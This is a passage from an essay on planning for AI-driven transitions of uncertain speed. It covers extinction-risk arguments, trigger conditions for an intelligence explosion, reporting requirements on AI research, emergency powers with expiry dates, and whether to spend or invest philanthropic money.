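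A fast transition might offer a better reason to expect the risk to stay low. AI could bring most of the dangerous inventions within a few decades, and institutions run by AI might then keep the risk low indefinitely. But this relies on the same uncertain mechanisms as lock-in. At a risk of 0.01 per cent a century, a civilisation would survive for about a million years on average, and no human institution has lasted even 10,000 years. The model also gives every surviving century the same value, although a very stable society could be a horrible one.

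A faster transition need not increase the total danger. If the risk comes from particular inventions, compressing them into a decade doesn't add to their number, but it leaves less time to prepare for each. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the yearly risk of a global catastrophe to rise significantly for many years. They also cite evidence that societies invest more in safety as they get richer, though this helps only if they get richer before the dangers appear.

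Thorstad's argument weakens claims that preventing extinction is astronomically valuable. It doesn't affect the ordinary reason to prevent extinction, which is that billions of people would die.

### Planning for more than one speed

Someone who thinks a fast transition has a 20 per cent chance still has to plan for the 80 per cent chance that it won't happen. They can decide which safeguards to start early by comparing how long each would take to set up with how much warning they are likely to get. If a treaty takes six years to negotiate and the signs of an explosion appear three years ahead, negotiations that wait for those signs will finish too late. An emergency plan that takes six months to write could wait longer, though writing it early would have little downside.

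Conditional rules can help whether the transition is fast or slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on what would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Restrictions on claiming resources in space might take effect once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's. If change is slow, such rules go unused for decades and do little harm.

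They work only if somebody can tell when the condition has been met. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research is done by AI and how quickly their algorithms are improving. This looks like the best early step, since the figures would be useful even if they showed no explosion was coming.

Emergency powers need more care. Officials may keep powers they no longer need if the transition turns out to be slow, and a fast transition might lock those powers in. Firm expiry dates reduce both dangers, although a strong enough government could ignore them.

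The same uncertainty affects whether to spend money now or invest it for the distant future. Investing is a good plan if our descendants will still have important choices to make, but it could be useless if the decisive choices come in the next twenty years. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* concedes that the case for trying to improve the long-term future depends on finding convincing things to do, and calls its own suggestions only potential actions. A sensible fund might therefore pay now for the few projects with early deadlines and good evidence, and save the rest of its money in case change comes slowly.
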